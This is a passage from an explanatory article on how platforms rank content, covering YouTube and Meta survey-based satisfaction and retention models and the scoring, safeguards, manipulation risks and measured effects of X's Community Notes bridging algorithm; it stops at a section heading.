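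Suppose a company ranked purely by valued watch time. A 20-minute video that 40% of its viewers would value scores 20 × 0.4 = 8, so it ranks below a 12-minute video that 80% would value, which scores 9.6. But an hour-long video that only 20% would value scores 12 and ranks above both, so the measure still favors length.

YouTube's most informative published result on how such changes affect watch time comes from its demotion of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, which used a quality score instead of a survey. The demotion cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take the result from Goodrow's account in a 2018 book by John Doerr, an early investor in Google, which owns YouTube. They don't give the size of the eventual gain, but the comparison with a holdout at least rules out YouTube's general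 growth as the explanation.

The episode also shows why a company might want survey answers even if it cares only about watch time. For the first few weeks, the demotion looked like a mistake. Higher viewer ratings in those weeks would have been a reason to keep the test running.

In 2019 YouTube also began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube reported that the time US viewers spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% that year. This drop in exposure doesn't show whether people were more satisfied or watched less overall.

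### What YouTube says about satisfaction now

When Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had new quality metrics, the company declined to discuss them or say whether it had abandoned watch time. YouTube still counts watch time and clicks, but it now talks more openly about satisfaction. A YouTube help page describes the recommendation system's goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. According to Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré of YouTube told creators in 2025 that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do.

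None of these statements includes the weight of a predicted rating relative to predicted watch time, so outsiders can't tell how often ratings change the order of videos. YouTube also seems to treat satisfaction and retention as almost the same thing. In an overview for creators, product manager Rachel Alves said the key aim of recommendations is to keep users coming back, according to Social Media Today.

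YouTube also surveys viewers about their homepage as a whole. In 2023 it asked whether the homepage that day had shown too much clickbait, too many celebrities or too few new topics. These answers can reveal problems that star ratings of single videos miss, such as a page full of good videos that are all alike.

### Meta's interest survey for Reels

A US federal judge found in November 2025 that Reels, Meta's feed of short recommended videos, had become the most-used part of Facebook. PPC Land (2026) reported from the ruling that Americans now spend most of their Facebook time watching videos. In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels. Each day, Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5.

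Meta weights the answers to correct for who receives the survey and who responds. Suppose heavy users make up 30% of viewers but 60% of respondents. Each heavy user's answer then gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and everyone else's gets 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75. If heavy users say 60% of videos match their interests and the others say 40%, the raw average of 52% would overestimate how well the feed suits a typical viewer, and weighting corrects it to 46%.

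The survey produces thousands of answers a day, far fewer than Meta's records of likes and viewing time. Engineers therefore left the large ranking model unchanged and trained a small model that uses its output. The large model predicts many reactions for each user and video. The small one combines those predictions with some new information about the user and the video to estimate the probability of a favorable survey answer. It might learn, for instance, that a long expected viewing time is weak evidence of a favorable answer when the person is unlikely to like or share the video. To reduce noise, the engineers converted the five-point answers to yes or no before training.

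The paper compared the model with an older rule for guessing people's interests. Such rules relied on past engagement with predefined groups of topics, according to the paper's abstract in the 2025 ACM RecSys conference program, *Wednesday Poster Session*. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of true matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

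Together, these figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match, which is enough to reconstruct approximate results per 1,000 videos.

| Result per 1,000 videos | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Missed a match | 215 | 133 |
| Correctly predicted no match | 416 | 456 |

The older rule was hardly better than chance. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of about 39%, and predicting "no match" every time would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule was. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of its predicted matches are wrong. The rule was only a method of guessing interests, not the whole ranking system, so the 15-point gain in precision doesn't mean the feed improved by 15 points.

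In its final ranking, Meta uses the model to modestly boost videos with high predicted interest and demote those with low predicted interest. It also uses the model earlier, when gathering candidate videos. This earlier use may matter more for unusual tastes, because the final stage can't promote a video that never reached it.

In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If about 39% of ratings were high before the test, the increase would bring them to 41%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and rule violations fell by 0.34%. Meta says people saw more niche videos and fewer generically popular ones. The model was built to find videos that people would rate highly, so the higher ratings are largely to be expected. The engagement gain is more surprising, and it is very large for a ranking change. However, Meta doesn't define "total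 user engagement" or say how long the test ran. It also reports that retention improved wherever it used the model, but doesn't say by how much.

### Asking people whether they will come back

The other Meta system, Retentive Relevance, uses a survey question directly about retention. After a recommended video, people say how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Bakhshi and colleagues first interviewed eight users to check that they understood the question, and seven could consistently tell it apart from the questions about interests and time well spent.

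The researchers then tested whether an answer helped predict what the person did the next day. They counted someone as returning if that person watched more recommended videos than the least active 5% of active users. Their starting model used each person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, the person's reaction to the video, the video's topic and creator, and traits such as age group. They then added the answers to one survey question at a time.

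The table includes AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Survey answer added | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, little history | AUC, little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
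| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues say it helped more for people with little history on the platform, which is true of AUC but not of accuracy. For these people, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, comment or share did. It makes sense that a direct answer would help with such users, because the company has little other information about them.

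But an answer depends on the person as well as the video. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably say "very likely" after almost any video. The 28-day history accounts for part of this, but not for what people know about their own plans, such as a long train journey tomorrow. Such plans help predict who will return, but they can't help rank videos because they apply equally to all of them. The next-day forecast doesn't test whether the same person's answers differ between videos, or whether showing that person more of the videos with higher answers brings them back, and ranking requires both.

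The forecast also used people's actual answers, whereas the feed has to rely mostly on predicted ones. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the answers shared little information with engagement signals, which they count as an advantage. But it also makes the answers harder to predict, because their production model relies largely on engagement predictions, past activity and facts about the video. If behavior reveals little about how people will answer, the ranking won't reflect much of what made the answers useful.

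The team dealt with this by acting only on the model's more confident predictions. If p is the estimated probability of a favorable answer, then:

final score = base score + boost − penalty

boost = α if p is above 0.76, otherwise 0

penalty = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, otherwise 0

α and β are weights the company can adjust. If β is 0.5, a video with a p of 0.30 loses 0.04 and one with a p of 0.10 loses 0.14, while a video with a p of 0.50 keeps its score. The researchers chose the upper cutoff so that 80% of the videos above it would have favorable answers, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it would have unfavorable ones. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse. If they also excluded neutral answers when calculating the 80% and 60%, the model's accuracy across all answers is lower than those figures.

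### Results of the 14-day test

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% | ±0.026 |
| Communication activity | +0.05% | ±0.04 |
| Like rate | +0.17% | ±0.10 |
| Skip rate | −0.19% | ±0.09 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% | ±0.10 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper calls these figures both percentages and percentage points. They are presumably relative percentages, because a count of sessions can't rise by a percentage point.

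An increase of 0.03% means three extra visits for every 10,000. On a platform with billions of users that is still a lot of visits, but the low end of the margin of error is almost zero. The researchers also list only the statistically significant changes, without saying how many measures they checked. If they checked 20 that the system hadn't affected, about one would appear significant by chance. The reductions in reports and negative feedback are many times their margins of error, so chance does not plausibly explain them.

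The paper does not report time spent or daily users. It also gives no separate results for people with little history, so the only evidence of a benefit for them is the next-day forecast. It does not state whether Meta kept the system after the test.

TikTok's results look similar. *USM* (2024), a paper by its researchers, describes a model that learned from surveys which videos people found inappropriate. After the model launched, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Survey models seem fairly good at removing videos people don't want, even when any effect on visits is tiny.

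### Does ranking by surveys raise retention?

The 2024 workshop paper reported that no clear public evidence on this was known. Meta has since published two favorable results, but it did not state the size of one effect, and the other is barely distinguishable from zero. Meta employees designed, ran and reported both tests, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

In an October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the question as a way to capture users' long-term intentions. They claimed less during review, and in the published version they state that a next-day forecast and a 14-day test don't establish longer-run value to users.

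Meta's two papers also appear to conflict. In the forecast, people's answers about whether a video matched their interests added almost nothing to predictions of whether they would return the next day. Yet Meta says that ranking by the same question improved retention. Both can be true, because one well-matched video probably doesn't decide whether someone opens the app the next day, but seeing more of them every day might. If so, a company that dropped every question that failed the next-day forecast would lose some that improve retention when used to rank a live feed.

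The wording of the survey question matters too. When Facebook demoted posts that people would call bad for the world, the number of sessions fell. A question about a person's own interests is much closer to what brings that person back than a question about other people's interests.

### What happens when retention picks the question

People who answer "Was this video worth your time?" are judging a video they have already watched, and they can easily say no. To answer the question about returning, they have to predict their own return visits, which the company wants to increase.

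A survey model that raises sessions is much easier to keep, because its team doesn't have to persuade anyone to accept a loss, as the team behind "bad for the world" did. Reports and negative feedback also fell in Meta's test, so users probably benefited as well.

But a survey question that a company keeps because its answers predict whether people return has the same weakness as one chosen to match a misinformation score. If the answers and retention rise together, the answers add little evidence that people are better off. A question the company discarded might have shown when people were returning to something they regretted. The question it kept can still help correct for clicks and likes, which are often poor guides even for a company that cares only about retention.

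*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), about another large platform, describes questionnaire answers as directly reflecting "the user's true satisfaction". Whether they do depends heavily on what the questionnaire asks. A person can honestly say that a video about vintage watches matches their interests and also wish they watched fewer such videos.

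### Retention as value and as habit

There are good reasons to treat retention as a sign of value. Someone deciding whether to open an app isn't yet in the middle of a video, so the decision should depend less on impulse than the decision to watch one more. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's forward-looking side decides whether to visit. Facebook's users became less active over two years without clickbait penalties, and YouTube eventually benefited from demoting tabloid videos, which suggests that people gradually use a feed less if it disappoints them. They also have alternatives, since the judge in the 2025 case found Reels, TikTok and YouTube Shorts practically indistinguishable in function and user experience. People who keep returning to Reels therefore have some reason to prefer it, but they may still be better off using none of these apps.

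The argument is weaker if people open the app without really deciding to, as they may when they are waiting for a bus or a notification appears. Retention would then have the same defect as watch time, because the user's impulsive side would be driving the visits too. Goodrow, for example, regretted his late nights, but he probably didn't stop using YouTube the next day.

The wording of Meta's question doesn't help separate the two. Bakhshi and colleagues based it on a psychological theory in which people's intentions predict their behavior. But people who are asked how likely they are to return give a forecast, and an accurate forecast includes habits they would like to break. Someone trying to give up late-night videos may truthfully answer "very likely". If the system learns from that answer, it will recommend more of the videos that keep them up.

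The fall in complaints is some evidence of real value, because stronger habits alone wouldn't explain why fewer people pressed "not interested". Part of the fall probably results from the model's design, since it uses signs of negative feedback as inputs and ranks videos people tend to reject lower. Viewers benefit from seeing fewer of those videos either way. But people rarely report a video for being too hard to stop watching, so complaints are a poor measure of habit.

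A longer experiment wouldn't settle the question on its own, because a habit can last for years. A company could instead ask people in both groups, a day later, whether they were glad they had opened the app or wished they had spent less time on it. YouTube's homepage survey shows that asking about a whole visit is feasible, although a test would need very many answers to detect a change as small as the one in sessions. Neither of Meta's papers reports asking such questions.

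## How Community Notes scores agreement between people who usually disagree

Surveys show a company what each person values, which can include attacks on political opponents, as the Twitter audit found. Another approach is to look for items valued by people who usually disagree. Researchers call evidence of such agreement a bridging signal, and they call ordering items by it bridging-based ranking.

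The second term comes from a white paper by Aviv Ovadya, who proposed that platforms reward behavior that "leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences", even on divisive topics. *Bridging Systems* (2023), by Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, develops the proposal with specific signals and metrics. It applies the idea to anything that directs people's attention, including recommender systems, online collective dialogues and deliberations led by a human facilitator.

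Community Notes on X, which attaches corrections to posts and doesn't order the feed, is the best-documented bridging system in use. Its team was pursuing bridging before the term was common. Keith Coleman, who leads the product, told Asterisk in *The Making of Community Notes* that when his team tested prototypes in early 2020, it wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the system works, which they can't do with the survey models at Facebook and YouTube.

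### What a note is and who decides whether to show it

A note is usually one or two sentences explaining why a post may be misleading, with links to sources. Volunteers called contributors write the notes and rate one another's as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and they can tick reasons for their rating. Joining requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, among other things. New contributors start by rating and can write notes once enough of their ratings have matched the final outcomes.

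Other users see a note only if it passes the scoring system. It then appears directly under the post for everyone.

Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group could approve a note that everyone else rejected. On 3 March 2022, the company announced that notes would need approval from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) published the method in their paper *Birdwatch*, and it is still the core of the system.

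### The scoring model

The system counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then tries to explain each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

- The overall mean reflects how favorably contributors rate notes in general.
- The rater intercept is one person's leniency. If someone calls nearly everything helpful, their approval says little about a particular note.
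- The note intercept is how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. This is the number that decides whether X shows it.
- The two factors place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if they are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.20, the rater intercept 0.10, the note intercept 0.30 and the note factor 0.5. For a rater with a factor of 0.5, the product of the two factors is 0.25, so the prediction is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.85. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.5, the product is −0.25 and the prediction falls to 0.35.

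The system works out the factors from the ratings alone. Nobody labels raters as left or right, and the system doesn't use data on whom they follow. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions fit the ratings. If two people keep agreeing about notes that divide everyone else, giving them similar factors improves the fit. Chance determines which side ends up positive. Meta's *Community Notes* likewise describes people's past ratings as one clue to whether they have different views.

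Streaming services use the same kind of model to recommend films, relying on the product of the factors to predict which films match a viewer's taste. Community Notes estimates that product in order to remove it, leaving the note intercept. The intercept is the same for every viewer, which makes it a quality metric, like a clickbait score.

### Why the model is reluctant to call a note helpful

The fitting method is regularized least squares. The system looks for the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

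squared prediction errors + 0.15 × squared intercepts + 0.03 × squared factors

The last two terms are penalties that pull the estimates toward zero unless the ratings support larger values. They matter because most notes have few ratings. In the 2022 dataset, half of all notes had four or fewer.

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose only people with a factor of +1 rate a note, and all of them call it helpful. With the mean and rater intercepts at zero, any note intercept and factor that add up to 1 fit these ratings perfectly, so the penalties determine which pair the model uses. Equal penalties would give the note an intercept of 0.50, but the actual penalties give it a factor of 0.83 and an intercept of only 0.17. More approval from the same side can't raise the intercept any further. To raise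 it, the note needs support from people elsewhere on the line, because a large positive factor would predict their ratings wrongly.

Wojcik and colleagues chose these penalties because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. They set the threshold for showing a note at an intercept of 0.40. They labeled notes at −0.08 or below "not helpful", and those in between needed more ratings. X now also requires the note factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean too far to one side.

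### Two notes with the same average rating

Suppose eight people rate two notes. Six have a factor of +1 and two have a factor of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the overall mean and the rater intercepts to zero and leave out the penalties.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from the six at +1 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| "Helpful" from the two at −1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
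| Note factor | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Note intercept | 0.50 | 0.83 |

For P, the intercept plus the factor must equal 1, and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0, so both are 0.50. For Q, the sum is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 and the difference is 1, so the intercept is 0.83.

In this simple case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many people are on each side. Two raters on the smaller side together count as much as six on the larger one. If 90 people at +1 approved a note and ten at −1 rejected it, the note would have passed the old 84% rule, but its intercept would be 0.50.

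These values are not comparable with the real threshold of 0.40, so P's 0.50 doesn't mean that X would show P. In the real system, the overall mean and the raters' leniency account for part of every rating, and the penalties shrink what remains.

The example also shows that the score measures agreement, not accuracy. P might be a correct note that two people reject because it embarrasses their side, and Q might be a friendly but mistaken one, yet their scores would not change. Wojcik and colleagues therefore tested the notes on Twitter users who weren't contributors. Democrats found the algorithm's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The notes also made readers less likely to agree with misleading posts.

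### Filters and checks around the core model

Since 2022, the system has fitted the model twice each time it scores notes. The first fit gives each note a provisional label, and the system then calculates how often each person's early ratings matched those labels. Originally, it counted only a note's first five ratings, and only if they were made in the note's first 48 hours, so that nobody could improve their record by copying a published result. The second fit left out people who matched less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many poor notes. Together, these filters removed about half of all raters and ratings.

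The filter keeps out careless raters, but it also excludes people who are often right when the consensus is wrong. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites the concern that such rules push people with minority views toward the majority.

X later added models for particular places and subjects. According to the Community Notes technical guide (2025), one model covers countries where the program is well established and another covers areas where it is newer. For topic models, the system first finds posts containing certain key terms. It trains a classifier on those posts with the terms removed, so that it can recognize posts on the same topic that use other words. The system then fits a separate scoring model to the notes on each topic. Each topic model has its own factors, so the system can represent someone who sides with one group on a war and another on domestic politics.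 The topic models skip the rater filter because it would leave them with too few ratings.

To account for uncertainty, the system also adds invented ratings to a note and refits the model to see how far the intercept could move, according to the overview in *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper introducing a dataset of notes. A note that passes must then wait at least 30 minutes. If a separate model predicts that the note will later lose its status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes longer while more ratings come in. If more raters than expected, given their viewpoints, tick a reason that calls the note incorrect, it has to meet a higher threshold.

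Even with all the later checks, the note intercept largely determines whether X publishes a note. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated the intercepts from public data and compared them with X's decisions. In 99.3% of random pairs of one published note and one rejected note, the published note had the higher intercept. Problems in the core model therefore affect which notes X publishes.

### One line for every disagreement

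The model gives each person a single factor, so it can represent only one way of disagreeing. This was reasonable in 2022, when the data were thin and a second factor reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add more factors as the program grew. By June 2026, more than a million people had rated enough notes to be included when fitting the model, but X still used one factor.

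Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is enough by fitting the model to most of the ratings and predicting the rest. With no factors, the typical error was 0.377 on a 0-to-1 scale. One factor reduced it to 0.309, a second to 0.290 and a third only to 0.289. The first factor looks like left versus right, and it splits active raters into two camps. The researchers interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press, because it matters most for notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine.

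The second factor captures more than how people rate notes on COVID and Ukraine. When the researchers estimated people's factors from eight other topics alone, the second factor still helped predict how the same people rated notes on those two subjects, and it helped more than the first. But this re-estimated factor matched the original only weakly, so the evidence that people differ in a second way is stronger than the evidence that they differ in their trust in institutions.

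It may seem obvious that X should add the second factor, but an example suggests that the effect would depend on who is in the majority. Suppose left and right have equal numbers of raters, and on both sides everyone who trusts institutions approves a note and everyone who distrusts them rejects it. Ignoring penalties, the note's intercept would be:

| Share of raters on each side who trust institutions | With one factor | With two factors |
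|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With one factor, left and right seem to agree about the note, and its score depends on how many of its raters trust institutions. With two factors, the model accounts for the split between people who trust institutions and people who don't, and gives both groups equal weight. Adding the second factor would lower the scores of notes that defend official advice when most raters trust institutions, and raise them when most don't.

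The real data look most like the middle row. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. The low-scoring notes had low intercepts whether the researchers fitted one factor or two, so adding the second wouldn't get them published under the current rule. Some may simply be worse notes. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should require agreement on both factors, which would be stricter than today's rule, or on either one, which would be looser.

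Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford and X, warn in *Gaming Consensus* that extra factors may capture differences in writing style, tone or humor. The system might then reward a note for pleasing both people who like jokes and people who don't, which isn't the kind of disagreement Community Notes was meant to bridge. If the second factor does reflect trust in institutions, this concern doesn't apply to it, but a system that adds factors automatically can't distinguish a political divide from a stylistic one.

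### Dependence on who rates

Contributors choose what to rate, whereas Facebook and YouTube survey random samples. In the 2022 study, most ratings came from people who saw the post while using Twitter normally, so an author's followers were more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts. A small minority of contributors also supplies most of the ratings. If these people differ from everyone else, the line the model learns will reflect their disagreements.

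Contributors are also partisan in the notes they write. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fell on the same side of the political factor as their author, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scoring is meant to compensate for this, but it can only do so if enough people from the other side rate the note.

Small language communities often can't provide enough ratings. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek rate to 11.7%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from a lack of raters, although notes in Hindi remained below average after the adjustment.

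Simulations suggest that the supply of ratings strongly affects how many helpful notes get published. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated notes and raters with known positions, then ran X's published code on the ratings. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the system failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as unevenly distributed as they are on X, it usually missed more than 40%, even though every rater was honest. If raters also varied a lot in leniency, it missed more than 80%.

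These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that each note has one true level of helpfulness. The settings being compared also differ in more than the number of ratings. Still, the comparison suggests that the formula works well when people rate everything, and that most of its errors come from what people choose to rate and how they use the scale.

After accounting for viewpoint, the basic model also gives every rater who passes the filter equal influence, regardless of how good their judgment is. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point this out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* and propose also estimating each rater's reliability. They expect this would let the system reach a decision with fewer ratings and make it harder to manipulate.

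### Strategic rating

People can rate notes dishonestly to keep a good one hidden or to get a bad one shown. Keeping a good note hidden is simpler because a note needs support from both sides to be shown, so opponents only have to withhold theirs.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note was rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. The note might have lost its status anyway, because once X shows a note, people who disagree with it add new ratings.

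Truong and colleagues simulated raters who deliberately marked down any note they found helpful. The rater filter removed most of these raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, every note the system published was unhelpful. The filter failed because it compares raters with the consensus, which the dishonest raters had by then changed.

Such a collapse is unlikely on X, where 12% of the raters in the 2026 data would be about 130,000 people. However, an organized group can hide a single note if it makes up a large share of the people who rate that note, even if it is less than 12% of all raters.

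Getting a weak note shown is harder, because fake support has to appear to come from both sides. If a thousand accounts always vote together, the model will treat them as one camp and attribute their approval to viewpoint. But the model estimates viewpoints only from past ratings, so coordinated accounts can be scored as people who disagree. Selvam and colleagues tested the core model for this weakness using production data from January 2025. Among notes with at least ten ratings and intercepts below the median of 0.24, up to 10.7% could have been lifted over the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings, or 7.0% under a narrower assumption about which viewpoints the accounts could imitate.

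The vulnerable notes were mostly mediocre. At most 1% of notes in the lowest quarter could be lifted this way, which implies roughly 20% in the quarter above it. None of the notes that the system already rated clearly unhelpful could be lifted. "Lower quality" means only that the algorithm had given the note a low score, so the 10.7% may include accurate notes that one side disliked.

The researchers also showed mathematically that a "not helpful" rating can, in rare cases, raise a note's score, which they consider undesirable.

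These tests covered only the core model. X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings. It recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that does poorly in this check needs more ratings. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, though this does little against accounts that already imitate both sides. Someone could therefore presumably get fewer than 10.7% of notes past all these checks.

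X added another check as a result of the research. It now invites some contributors to rate particular notes and recalculates each score from these ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. Few coordinated accounts will be among those invited. If X invited 1% of contributors to rate each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence. Contributors can still rate notes without an invitation, so the check doesn't reduce the total number of ratings.

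This brings Community Notes closer to the surveys at Facebook and YouTube, where the company decides whom to ask. But the sample includes only contributors, so it can't correct for how they differ from X's other users. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable. They did publish a weakness in their own product, however, and others can check their result using the open data.

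The new check protects only against bad notes that look good. If an organized group votes down an accurate note, the invited raters can't get it shown by scoring it favorably. Discarding the ratings of coordinated accounts can help in both cases, but most of the other safeguards work by delaying or blocking notes. They make X less likely to attach a bad correction to a post, but more likely to leave a misleading post uncorrected while people are still reading it.

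## What Community Notes achieves and who has adopted it

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter surveyed 15,935 users who weren't contributors to test whether notes change beliefs. They showed participants potentially misleading tweets, and showed a random subset the notes as well. People who saw notes that the bridging algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim. The share who strongly disagreed was 44% with a note and 29% without one. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

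An earlier survey, in December 2021, gave a larger reduction of 41%. The April figure is more reliable because the researchers had used the December survey to choose among eight algorithms, and the top performer's lead in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck.

The notes had no significant effect when the researchers asked people whether the tweet was accurate instead of whether they agreed with its claim. The researchers suspect some readers accept that a particular fact is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

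Readers also seem to trust notes more than plain warning labels. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people, whatever their politics, considered notes more trustworthy than labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers". However, the labels gave no explanation, and people may prefer to be told what is wrong with a post. If so, they might trust an equally detailed note from a professional just as much.

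### Sharing before and after a note appears

In August and September 2022, Twitter ran a live test in which only some users could see the notes. Those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated tweets. The true effect was probably larger, because Twitter couldn't always tell who had seen a note.

Every repost exposes more people to a post, so a test on individuals can't measure how a note affects the post as a whole. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these, for 48 hours after its note appeared, with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average closely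 matched the post's earlier views, likes, replies and reposts.

| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. Of every 100 reposts that a noted post would have received without a note, about 75 came before the note appeared. The note prevented about 12 of the other 25.

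These results fit Twitter's live test. If views fall by 13.5% and each viewer is 25% to 34% less likely to repost, reposts should fall by 35% to 43%, which is close to the 46% that Slaughter and colleagues estimated. Their comparison posts may have been less misleading than the posts with notes, since the notes proposed for them had failed. But the conclusions hardly changed when the researchers used only comparison posts whose notes had scored well.

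The next table divides the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took.

| Time from post to note | Reposts after the note | All reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Half of the notes took longer than about 23 hours, but posts spread much faster. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai et al., 2024) found that noted posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours.

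The delays in the table date from 2023. X has since sped up its scoring and begun automatically attaching existing notes to other posts with the same image or link. However, its waiting period for notes that pass adds delay.

A note can stop much of a post's later sharing but have little effect on its total sharing, which may also explain why studies of notes seem to contradict each other. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and another by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

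### Deletions and angrier replies

Some users delete a post after it gets a note, which stops people from sharing the original. In Chuai and colleagues' data on 237,677 posts with proposed notes, users deleted 17.3% of those with a displayed note and 9.8% of the others. The note may not be responsible for the whole gap in this simple comparison, because posts with displayed notes are probably wrong more often and attract more criticism, and either could lead a user to delete them.

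Notes reduce the number of replies but seem to make the remaining ones angrier. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) reports this effect based on an analysis of about 2.1 million replies to 1,281 posts. Some of the outrage may be aimed at the person who posted the false claim, so it doesn't necessarily mean that readers reject the note.

### Why most notes never appear

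By Andreou and Sirivianos' count, X publishes about 11% of proposed notes. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Express Tribune, put the figure below 10%. Among posts with at least one proposed note, the share that get a published note is higher (16.9% in the 2023 data), because several people may propose notes on the same post.

Notes prevented only about 2% (0.169 × 0.116) of all reposts of posts with a proposed note, assuming noted posts got as many reposts as the others. The figure is higher if noted posts were more popular.

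A low publication rate isn't necessarily a failure, since some proposed notes are wrong, redundant or mere opinion. A more informative measure is the share of posts found false by professional fact-checkers that have a note. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) applied this measure to posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025. On X, 20.5% had a note, compared with 3.0% on Instagram, where Meta runs a similar program. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

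Some of these posts may have no note because nobody wrote one, or because too few people rated it. On divisive subjects such as voter fraud, the agreement requirement also lets one party's supporters keep an accurate note hidden by rejecting it. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calls this a partisan veto. He writes as an advocate for professional fact-checkers, but Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter had also warned that, in an extreme case, the system might identify good notes only on trivial topics. They added that in practice it had produced good notes on contentious political and health subjects.

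### Whether showing more notes would cost trust

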